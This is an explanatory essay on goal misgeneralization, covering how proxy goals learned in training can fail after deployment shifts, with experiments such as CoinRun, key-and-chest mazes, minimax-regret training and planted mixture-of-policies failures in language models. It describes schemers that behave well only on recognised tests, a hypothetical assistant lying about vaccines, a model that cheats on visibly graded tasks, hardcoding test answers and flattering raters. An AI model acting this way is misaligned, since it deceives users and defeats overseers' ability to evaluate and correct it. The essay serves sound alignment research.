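# How Deployment Conditions Separate Learned Proxy Goals from Intended Behavior

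## Proxy goals and the gap between training and deployment

A machine-learning model learns its behavior from examples and feedback, unlike an ordinary program, which follows rules that someone wrote. Developers can observe the model in the situations they choose for training and testing, but it encounters other situations after release. A *proxy goal* is something the model learned to pursue because, in training, pursuing it worked as well as doing what the developers wanted. If pursuing the proxy no longer achieves what the developers wanted after release, the model may still pursue it skillfully.

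### How a model comes by its behavior

Developers build general-purpose AI systems in stages (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In pre-training, the model learns patterns from huge amounts of text, images or audio. Post-training then adapts this base model for use, often through *reinforcement learning*. In this method, the model produces an output, some process scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numerical strengths of its internal connections) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score, called the *reward*, may come from people who judge which answers they prefer or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests.

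Training produces a *policy*, the rule that maps what the model observes to what it does. An agent in a video game observes the pixels on the screen and acts by pressing buttons. A chatbot observes the conversation so far and produces the next piece of text or a command to a tool. Developers do not write the policy by hand, and they cannot simply read it off the weights.

The *training distribution* is the range of situations sampled in training and how often each kind occurs. *Deployment* means putting the system to its intended use, inside or outside the company. A situation unlike those sampled in training is *out of distribution*, and a systematic difference between training and deployment situations is a *deployment shift*. Some shift seems unavoidable. Developers post-train language models on a curated set of tasks, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional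 Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) points out that actual use is broader than any such set.

Training can continue after release. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether models might fake good behavior in training, assumes that developers will keep sampling a released model's interactions, scoring them and updating the policy. So the release date matters less here than whether training has already included a given kind of situation.

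### Gold coins and gold cupcakes

Carlsmith's report also gives an example in which developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. Collecting gold coins is the *specified goal*, meaning what the training process rewards and would still reward in other circumstances if the reward process stayed the same. Suppose coins are the only gold things in the training environment. A model that has learned to get gold things in general will collect the same coins, and earn the same reward, as a model that has learned to get coins. Getting gold things in general is a proxy goal.

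If both models are placed in an environment where gold cupcakes are much easier to reach than coins, and the reward process stays the same, the first model goes for the cupcakes and its reward drops, while the second keeps collecting coins. The cupcakes create a *distinguishing situation*, one in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different results. The training environment happened to contain no such situations.

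The *intended goal* is what the developers actually want, and it can differ from the specified goal even if the model learns no proxy. For example, developers might reward a model for collecting coins because they want money, when some of the coins are counterfeit. Carlsmith notes that a model might in principle miss a badly chosen specified goal and learn one its developers like better. I would not count on this, but it shows why "differs from what training rewarded" and "differs from what people wanted" need separate names.

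Carlsmith concedes that the specified goal is not a very clean idea. If human raters reward helpful answers, the specified goal could be helpfulness, or it could be whatever the raters approve of, depending on how much of the rating process one holds fixed. He leans toward helpfulness.

### Four reasons for a good score

A high reward in training is compatible with several quite different models. Carlsmith sorts them first by whether they engage in *training-gaming*, which means that the model understands how its training works and aims deliberately at some part of the reward process. He compares them to engineers at a widget company:

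- *Training saints* pursue the specified goal itself. They resemble engineers who are just trying to make the widgets the company wants.
- *Misgeneralized non-training-gamers* pursue a proxy goal and pay no attention to the reward process. The gold-things model belongs here, along with the engineer who is working on a slightly different widget that happens to pass review.
- *Reward-on-the-episode seekers* do aim at the reward process, because they value scoring well for its own sake. Their counterpart is the engineer who simply likes good performance reviews.
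- *Schemers* aim at reward as a means to an end: they do well in training so that they, or other AI systems, will have more power later.

Real models can mix these. A more recent scheme, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, widens the third group to "fitness-seekers", which pursue reward or something else closely tied to being selected for deployment. It also includes "kludges", patchworks of narrower motivations that together earn a high reward on the training tasks. Kludges matter for proxy goals because a proxy need not be a single aim that applies everywhere, and might operate only when the model is writing code, for example.

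The gold-things model can fail without deception. Its failure requires no awareness that it is in training, that rewards exist, or that anybody cared about coins in particular. It would have gone for a gold cupcake on the first day if there had been one, which makes it easier to catch than a schemer, which would behave well on any test it recognized. But catching it this way requires testers to think of including gold objects other than coins.

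A model can still deceive people later to achieve its proxy goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings in restaurants, when the intended goal was to book them wherever she preferred. During the pandemic she asks for a video call, and the assistant tells her something false about vaccines to get her to the restaurant.

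These models are hard to tell apart from the outside because they may all behave the same way in training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misalignment of current systems as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. If that is right, some failures that seem to come from innocent proxies will be caused by fitness-seeking.

### Wrong goal or lost skill

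In *goal misgeneralization*, a model competently pursues a wrong goal in situations unlike those it was trained in. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with a capability failure, in which the model no longer does anything sensible.

An agent studied by Shah and colleagues failed one test because it lost skill and another because it had learned the wrong goal. The agent moves through a simulated 3D world full of obstacles and must visit colored spheres in the right order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing reward for each wrong one. In training it often has a partner, a bot that knows the order, and it learns to follow the bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it could no longer navigate well and got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead swapped in a bot that always visits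 the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed it around the obstacles and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its past reward. It ended up far below zero, while an agent that stood still or wandered at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. This is the main reason to worry more about wrong goals than about lost skill.

Shah and colleagues set three conditions for calling such a case goal misgeneralization. The behavior in the new setting must not fit the intended goal, it must fit some other goal, and the model must still be capable of pursuing the intended one. By "capable" they mean that a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of extra training, would produce the intended behavior. They call this definition provisional.

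Langosco and colleagues offer a more mathematical test, which compares two probabilities for a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did in the new environment. The first, p_agt(τ), is the probability of τ if it came from an agent pursuing some reward function, averaged over many candidate functions. The second, p_dev(τ), is the probability of τ if it came from a "device", a fixed policy with no aim. The policy has misgeneralized its goal if reward is low and p_agt(τ) is larger on average than p_dev(τ). In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one path and got lost when it left that path. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large settings, so in practice people judge by looking at the policy's behavior.

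Barzdukas and colleagues built a case in which lost knowledge cannot explain a language model's failure. They fine-tuned a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on the A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 percent, while accuracy on B fell from 40 percent to zero, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Refusing is a weak example of a goal, and the researchers planted the failure, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often such failures arise on their own. It does establish that training can raise a model's score in one setting and sharply lower it in another without removing any ability.

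The distinction also affects what developers should do, because making a model more capable usually reduces clumsy mistakes but may not correct its goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is systematically wrong, a better world model only makes the policy more competent at pursuing the wrong goal.

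### Wrong goal or wrong reward

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly written reward by how well the model scores on the reward it was trained on. When the reward is badly written, the model does something unwanted and still scores well. The model that hoards counterfeit coins is an example, since it is doing what training rewarded. A model whose goal has misgeneralized, such as the one that chases cupcakes, scores poorly.

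In real systems, it can be hard to tell whether a proxy goal or a faulty reward caused a failure. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to shoplift. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fit the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, and they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the reward was at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed. Shah and colleagues do not choose between these explanations.

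Pursuit of a wrong goal is also hard to distinguish from incompetence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) observes that outside the laboratory a wrong goal will often make a system bad at its job too, and that developers are unlikely to deploy a system whose goals are very far off. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models repeatedly on the same tasks and split their errors into bias, which recurs across runs, and variance, which changes between them. Variance made up a larger share of the errors when the models reasoned or acted for longer. It is hard to describe a model that fails differently each time as pursuing a goal, but a consistent error doesn't establish that the model has one, since the error may come from a mistaken belief.

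### What "goal" means

This section uses "goal" as a summary of behavior that helps predict what a model will do next, without implying that the model has inner experience. Shah and colleagues consider behavior consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well, even if the model has no internal representation of the goal or desire to reach it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" in an equally minimal sense, counting even "the code should have a closing bracket after an opening bracket."

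Several descriptions of a system's goal usually fit the same record of its behavior, and only a new situation can distinguish between them. The evidence for goal misgeneralization is also still thin. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated it "weakly plausible", based on a few studies or narrow experiments. The rating reflects the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the problem.

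### Six kinds of shift

Six changes between training and deployment can separate a proxy goal from the intended one. The *setting* may be unfamiliar, as when a game agent that always found its coin at the end of the level runs past a coin placed elsewhere. The model may get new *tools*, so that a support assistant that learned to close complaints quickly may do so by issuing refunds. *Tasks* may run longer, so that an agent trained on short games keeps gathering shields after the last monster is dead. *Consequences* may become real, as when a model that harmlessly deleted files in a disposable test environment does the same on a company's server. *Users* may look for failures, for instance by presenting a harmful request as homework. And someone may *optimize* hard for a measured quantity, as when they pick the top-rated of a thousand drafts and get the one that best flatters the raters.

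One deployment often brings several of these changes at once. A coding agent trained on short sandbox exercises may work on an unfamiliar codebase for days at a time, have permission to change a live database, and receive messages from strangers. If the agent then does something unwanted, it may be hard to tell which change was responsible, and a test that varied only one of them could have missed the problem.

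## Why a proxy survives training and fails after a shift

In all six shifts, a model that pursues a proxy loses reward only in distinguishing situations. When these are rare in training, the model loses little reward, so training does little to correct it. The same model loses a great deal if such situations are common in deployment.

### Rare in training, common in use

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define this formally. They assume that the training reward correctly expresses the intended goal, so the only question is whether the model learns that goal or a proxy. They work with *levels*, which are fully specified situations, such as a single maze layout. A policy's *return* in a level is the total reward it collects there, with later rewards counting for less.

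A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Training in such a level gives no signal against pursuing the proxy. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible intended return by more than C. The definition requires only one such policy because policies that are equally good for the proxy can differ in their intended return. For example, a simulated mouse heading for the corner of a maze might have two shortest routes, only one of which passes the cheese that the designers want it to find.

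Three numbers then describe a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*:

- α is the share of C-distinguishing levels in training.
- β is their share in deployment, which is larger than α.
- C is the minimum loss that makes a level count as distinguishing.

All other levels are non-distinguishing. Levels where the proxy causes some loss, but never more than C, fall outside the definition. The worrying case is when α is close to zero and β is close to one.

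Suppose distinguishing levels make up 1 percent of levels in training (α) and 90 percent in deployment (β). The best policy gets a reward of 1 in every level. A policy that pursues the proxy also gets 1 in non-distinguishing levels, but gets 0 in distinguishing ones. Its average reward is 0.99 in training, which is 0.01 below the best possible, and 0.1 in deployment, which is 0.9 below. The policy is the same, but its shortfall is 90 times larger in deployment because distinguishing levels are more common there.

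A developer who saw an average return of 0.99 in training would probably be satisfied, since reinforcement learning rarely finds the best policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this imperfection with a tolerance, ε, and assume that training may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Their first theorem covers returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, then at least one of the policies that training may produce pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and falls short on the intended goal by more than β times C. This is because pursuing the proxy loses no return in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in the others, so the average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. If α is zero, even perfect training cannot exclude such a policy.

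The theorem shows that training *can* end this way, but not how likely it is to, because it leaves out *inductive bias*, the tendency of a given network and training method to learn some solutions more readily than others.

### Training on the levels where the model does worst

Standard reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize average return over a fixed mix of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare this with *minimax expected regret*. Regret is the gap between the best return possible in a level and the return the policy gets. For each policy, an adversary (in practice, another algorithm) picks the mix of levels on which that policy's regret is greatest. The aim of training is to find the policy whose greatest regret is smallest. If the mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese somewhere else.

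Their second theorem guarantees that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum loses at most ε under any mix of the available levels. Because the policy can see which level it is in, some policy acts optimally in every level and has zero regret. A policy within ε of that one has regret of at most ε under the worst mix, and therefore under the deployment mix too. With a tolerance of 0.01 in the example above, training for average return could produce a policy that loses 0.9 in deployment, while minimax regret would cap the loss at 0.01. The cap loosens if the policy sees only part of the level, or if the adversary fails to find the worst mix.

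The adversary maximizes regret because minimizing returns could fill training with mazes that no policy can solve, and the model would learn nothing useful from them. Regret in an unsolvable maze is zero, so the adversary gets no reward for generating one.

The method is attractive mainly because developers would not need to know the proxy in advance. They would still need to generate levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and to have a reward that is correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state both assumptions. The second is a strong one, because a reward is most likely to be badly specified in unusual situations.

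They tested the idea in three simulated mazes. In the third, training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so nearly every key was worth collecting, while test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The last column gives roughly what share of the training levels had to be distinguishing levels before *domain randomization*, the standard method of sampling from a fixed mix, generalized correctly.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
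|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below those shares, the policies trained with domain randomization still did well on ordinary levels, but on distinguishing levels they scored well on the proxy and poorly on the intended goal.

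The researchers compared domain randomization with two regret-based methods. *Prioritized level replay* stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them again. *ACCEL* does the same and also makes small random edits to the stored levels to produce similar ones. Both regret-based methods need an estimate of the best possible return on each level. The practical estimate is the highest return achieved on that level during training. The researchers also tried the exact value, which they computed by solving each maze with a graph algorithm, but developers would seldom have that value for a real task.

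In the corner maze, every regret-based method generalized correctly when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, but domain randomization did not. ACCEL with exact regret generalized correctly in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to 1 level in 100,000. In most cases the adversary, as intended, picked distinguishing levels much more often than they occurred in the underlying mix.

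The methods still failed in two ways. Replay can only repeat levels that it has already sampled, so each method became less reliable as distinguishing levels became rarer. The methods could also underestimate regret. In the keys maze, a policy is unlikely to reach a high return by chance when there are only 3 chests, so the best return on record can be far below the best possible one. Levels that need more training then appear to have little regret. With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse in this maze than domain randomization.

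Ordinary training needed about ten times as many distinguishing levels in one cheese maze as in the other, even though the reward is the same and each proxy is a location. Langosco and colleagues had found 2 percent sufficient in a video game with a misplaced coin. The difference between the mazes is hard to explain by counting levels, and inductive bias presumably accounts for some of it, so a developer could not take a safe value of α from one task and apply it to the next.

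### Choosing among policies the model already has

The mouse starts with no idea how to behave. A language model comes out of pre-training able to behave in many ways, and reinforcement learning may do little more than choose among them. Barzdukas and colleagues describe such a model as a mixture of policies:

π_w(y|x) = Σ_i w_i π_i(y|x)

Given a prompt x, the model produces an output y by following policy π_i with probability w_i. Each policy can behave differently on different kinds of prompt. The softmax formula, w_i = exp(η_i) / Σ_j exp(η_j), converts adjustable numbers η_i into these probabilities, so each is positive and they add up to 1.

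Let r_i be the average reward that policy i earns on the training prompts. The mixture as a whole earns r̄ = Σ_i w_i r_i. Training by gradient ascent, which adjusts each number in the direction that raises the average reward, changes η_i at the rate

w_i (r_i − r̄)

So η_i rises if policy i earns more reward than the mixture's average and falls if it earns less. As the worst policies lose weight, the average goes up, and policies that used to beat it may no longer do so. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum eventually goes to zero. Only rewards on training prompts affect the weights, so a policy could do anything on other prompts without losing weight.

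They also prove that when two policies earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common pulls ahead. Suppose two policies each earn a reward of 1 and start with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, while a third has a weight of 0.2 and earns nothing. The average reward is 0.8, so at the start η rises at a rate of 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12 for the first policy and 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04 for the second. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* finds a similar rich-get-richer effect for aspects of behavior that the reward ignores, such as whether a model feels happy or distressed while it completes a coding task.

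If no situation in training distinguishes a proxy from the intended goal, a policy that pursues the proxy can earn exactly the same reward as one that pursues the intended goal. In this model, the policy that was more common beforehand becomes even more common relative to the other.

In the Alice and Bob experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues tested the idea in a language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on 1,500 transcripts in which each character answered 375 questions under each label. The model then answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on 480 prompts labeled A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The probability of answering as Alice rose to 1, which explains why accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell to zero on B. The original model had scored 0.65 on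 the same questions, so reinforcement learning had mostly restored an ability that the fine-tuning had hidden. Training on label B instead selected Bob and reversed the result.

If Alice goes from giving half of the answers to giving all of them, accuracy on A should double, but the measured change did not quite match this. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to measuring accuracy with only the model's most likely output each time, which made a small initial lead for one character count as a large one. When they instead sampled outputs in proportion to their probability, accuracy went from 0.30 to 0.60.

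The effect persisted in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also persisted without labels, when one set of questions came from a reading test and the other from a science test. The results were less consistent when the two policies differed in reasoning language instead of name. After training on B, the model always reasoned in Chinese on B, as the second policy should. On A it sometimes went back to English and occasionally then answered correctly.

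Two larger versions imitate problems that developers might face. One, on task coverage, uses six labels, A to F, and 20 policies. Each policy answers questions under three labels and refuses the rest. Reinforcement learning on A, D and F selected the policy that answers exactly those three. Accuracy rose to about 60 percent on those labels and fell to zero on B, C and E.

The other version concerns time. Developers might regularly retrain a model on recent tasks to keep up with deployment. Barzdukas and colleagues labeled questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and created three policies, which answer questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse later ones. The model followed the 2024 policy 78 percent of the time at first, the 2025 policy 81 percent of the time after training on 2025 questions, and the 2026 policy 96 percent of the time after training on 2026 questions. Each round of training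 corrected the model's behavior on questions from the year it covered, but accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout.

The first round of retraining also fits the result about ties. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer 2025 questions, so training on those questions rewards them equally. The 2025 policy, which had three times as many transcripts in the fine-tuning data, became dominant.

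### What an engineered failure can establish

Besides planting the failures, Barzdukas and colleagues left out the policy developers would want. None of their three policies for the year experiment answers 2027 questions, so choosing among them could not have produced a model that did. In the coverage experiment, no policy answers all six labels. Such a policy would have tied with the narrow policy on A, D and F, and the starting weights would have mattered. Real language models may well begin with a strong inclination to help with every kind of task. The experiments are useful mainly as existence proofs and as models on which researchers can test remedies.

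The researchers made their set-up less artificial in several ways, one at a time, but found it hard to make all the changes at once. They were motivated by the possibility of a model that deliberately behaves well in training and badly later, but the mechanism does not require intention, and they expect that similar dynamics could occur in models with no such plan.

*Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a less artificial case from Anthropic. Qi and colleagues (August 2026) trained a version of the company's Claude model on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. The resulting model cheated and hacked on graded tasks. On requests unrelated to hacking or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do such things if it was told in the prompt that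 it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible. The model seems to have acquired a separate policy for graded tasks from training, although nobody had written one.

This behavior has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned a narrow habit of cheating wherever there are signs of grading. Or its goal may be a high grade, and it may do whatever the grader appears to reward, which would be a form of fitness-seeking. The two would probably produce similar behavior on most graded tasks.

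### One training record, many motivations

The behavioral selection model is a general account of why such ambiguities arise, and Barzdukas and colleagues regard their own mechanism as a clean special case of it. The account starts from *cognitive patterns*, the parts of an AI model's computation that influence its actions. Some of these actions make training more likely to keep and strengthen the patterns that caused them. To predict the AI model's motivations, one asks which patterns lead to the actions in training that would best secure those patterns' influence in deployment.

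Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges can all earn equally high reward in training. A kludge is a bundle of proxies fitted to the training distribution. It might write a test's expected answers directly into a program because that passed the tests, and flatter users because flattery got good ratings, without any single aim behind both. If exactly one way of behaving earns the most reward in training, all three will behave that way, which includes cheating wherever cheating earns more reward.

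A fitness-seeker and a kludge should behave differently once the environment changes. A capable fitness-seeker would look for new ways to score well, including unprecedented ones. A kludge has only the habits that training gave it, so it is less likely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently. It might instead fail in many small ways, with flattery in one setting and shortcuts in another. If a model cheats on coding tests, more tests of the same sort won't help its developer much in determining which of the two it is.

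A proxy can also become more common without being part of the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy policy whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. The researchers gave some actions a trait that was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. The paper uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. Training can only select from what the model already produces at least occasionally, so a trait that no action displays cannot spread, even if it would have done well.

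Training on more varied tasks is the obvious way to remove narrow proxies, because a habit that works in one environment will probably reduce reward in another. But it may also favor broad proxies. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that widely applicable patterns may have an advantage because training reinforces them in more circumstances.

*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of how more varied training could favor reward-seeking. It divides a language model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on skills specific to one environment. If reasoning about reward helps from the start and carries over between environments, while the specific skills do not, each added environment strengthens reasoning about reward in all of them. Above some critical number of environments, reasoning about reward becomes dominant. That number is higher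 if the model rarely reasoned about reward to begin with. The result depends on those conditions, and the post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduced a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which should make arguments like this one easier to test.

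### Which proxies get past training

Carlsmith argues that if a proxy goal is easy to separate from reward, developers can find it and penalize it. For example, if a model has learned to value curiosity, developers can put it in a situation where following its curiosity earns no reward, see that it does so anyway, and train the habit away. Carlsmith calls this "mundane adversarial training". It should work best on models that aren't training-gaming.

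Proxies therefore seem to survive when training does not produce the situations that would distinguish them from the intended goal. The best evidence comes from a variation on the maze experiments in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran ACCEL with a training mix that contained no distinguishing levels. The mouse misgeneralized when ACCEL's random edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but ACCEL was able to prevent the failure when the edits could do so.

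That inference is too strong as stated, though. In the corner maze, 1 in every 100 levels produced by domain randomization was a distinguishing level, and the proxy still survived. The loss from pursuing a proxy, averaged over training, has to be large enough for the algorithm to correct it. A proxy that causes a large loss, but only once in a million tasks, could survive for the same reason as one that never causes any. A developer who finds a distinguishing situation therefore also has to train on it often, which the regret-based methods do automatically.

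Training on cases where the proxy and the intended behavior conflict can correct the proxy only if the reward is higher for the intended behavior. If raters prefer flattering answers, adding more cases where flattery and honesty conflict will strengthen the flattery. The model must also sometimes try the intended behavior, or training cannot reinforce it.

Penalizing a proxy in one setting may only teach the model where not to pursue it. The year experiment is an extreme example, in which training on 2025 questions removed the refusals for 2025 but not for 2027. A developer who tested only on 2025 questions would have concluded that the problem was gone. Something similar could happen with a model trained not to cheat on coding tests, if it can tell coding tests from other work. So a proxy might survive even when training penalizes it in many situations, if those situations share a recognizable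 feature that deployment lacks.

Even where training leaves a gap, a model could learn the intended goal rather than a proxy and apply it in situations it has never met. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train beneficial traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. They mixed a small share of this data into ordinary post-training, and the model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health scenarios alone improved results on deception and on exploiting flaws in the reward, and training without any health or science data improved results on health.

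This suggests that the scenarios strengthened something more general than good behavior in the situations covered by training. But a benchmark score is an average, so rare situations have little effect on it, just as they do on training. If 1 percent of a benchmark's questions distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, a model that pursues the proxy can still score 99 percent.

The inference may also be true by definition. After any failure, someone can point to a situation that was missing or too rare in training and say that this is why the proxy survived. The inference is useful before release only if it helps developers work out which situations to look for.

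## Unfamiliar subjects and settings

When a model is used on a new subject or in a new setting, features that always occurred together in training may occur separately, and the model may have learned to rely on the wrong one.

### Features that always occur together

Shah and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a toy example in which an assistant learns from Alice's past choices how to book her flights. It scores each flight with a weighted sum of the cost, the number of stops and whether any of the trip is at night, then books the flight with the highest score. Alice's weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to find 1, −5 and 2. It has correctly learned that she dislikes stops, but it also gives higher scores to expensive flights and night flights.

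The first three flights below come from one of Alice's past choices, in which she took the non-stop flight. The last two come from an invented later choice.

| Flight | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |
| Non-stop, day, cost 4 | −4 | 4 |
| Non-stop, night, cost 9 | −12 | 11 |

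Each list in the training data had only one non-stop flight, so the weight on stops was enough to pick it out. When every flight is non-stop, the other two weights determine the choice, and the assistant books the expensive night flight.

Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure requires training varied enough for the model to learn skills that carry over to new situations, and a proxy that matches the intended goal in training but not afterwards. They consider both conditions easy to meet in real problems. They expect models to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who mostly care about things like food and love.

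In an unfamiliar setting, a model may fail because of a proxy goal, a habit or a lack of skill. If it has a proxy goal, it should keep pursuing the same outcome when its usual method is blocked. A habit is a fixed response to a cue, such as a phrase in the prompt. There is no sharp line between goals and habits, since a large enough collection of habits would look like a goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

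The founding experiment, from 2022, used a small game-playing agent far simpler than today's language models. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

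The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes. The researchers estimated how often this would happen if an agent could not see the coin. The trained agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so it may have been slightly attracted to the coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

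When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, the agent became much less likely to run past it, and more randomization reduced the problem further. Shah and colleagues varied how far from the end the coin could be. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect coins throughout the level.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though location had become an imperfect guide well before then. In another maze, the agent had to choose between an object with the right color and one with the right shape, and it usually chose the one with the right color.

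It is also unclear what the CoinRun agent learned, because moving right also takes it to the wall at the end of the level. The training method uses an *actor* network to choose moves and a *critic* network to predict future reward. The critic gave much higher values to positions at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there, so the two networks had learned different proxies from the same reward.

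The agent clearly kept its skill in the new setting. It got through levels full of obstacles, which it could not have done by repeating a memorized sequence of button presses. "Move right" is such a simple goal, however, that one could also call it a habit the agent carried out skillfully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization, which reflects how clear the experiment is and perhaps also how few equally clear cases have followed it.

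### Keys, trees and needless questions

Changing the number of objects can be enough to expose a proxy. In another 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent moved through a maze of keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, but picking up a key earned nothing. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it found, while test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

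In the test mazes, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. The detour lowered its return, because later rewards count for less. The researchers suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it came across them more often than it could open chests, and because collecting keys and opening chests were correlated in training.

The agent pursued keys wherever they were in the maze, which is more like having a goal than a habit. But it did not reliably distinguish those keys from the pictures in the top right corner of the screen, which show the keys it is already carrying. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures.

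Shah and colleagues describe an agent whose own success created an unfamiliar setting. The agent earned reward by chopping down trees in a small grid world, where trees grew back faster when more of them were left. It learned continuously, and the researchers never reset the world. At first it moved at random and rarely chopped a tree, so there were usually about 10. Every improvement in chopping brought more reward at this stage, so the rewards were consistent with both chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible as the agent's goal.

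The agent then became skilled enough to cut down nearly the whole forest. Its reward stayed close to zero for a long time, then recovered once it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut down every tree and could not recover.

The tree-chopping example seems a weaker case of a wrong goal than the keys example. Shah and colleagues say the agent could chop at different speeds, so in that sense it could have chopped sustainably. But it needed much more training to do so, and it may not yet have learned what happens to a forest with only two trees.

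"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" includes a language-model example that involved no reinforcement learning. Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, received a prompt containing 10 sample dialogues about arithmetic expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher handled new expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded, "What's 6?" The user replied that 6 was 6, and Gopher then gave the correct answer of 8.

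The prompt had instructed Gopher to give the answer once it knew the values of all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe the learned goal as asking at least one question before answering. Gopher's arithmetic was fine, so the problem was not a lack of skill. But "habit" describes the behavior at least as well as "goal" does, since every sample dialogue included a question before the answer.

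### Cues in the training data

Language models still pick up accidental patterns of this kind. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, trace some of them to how developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each designed to teach one behavior, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. If the prompts in a chunk happen to share a style, the model may learn to associate the style with the behavior.

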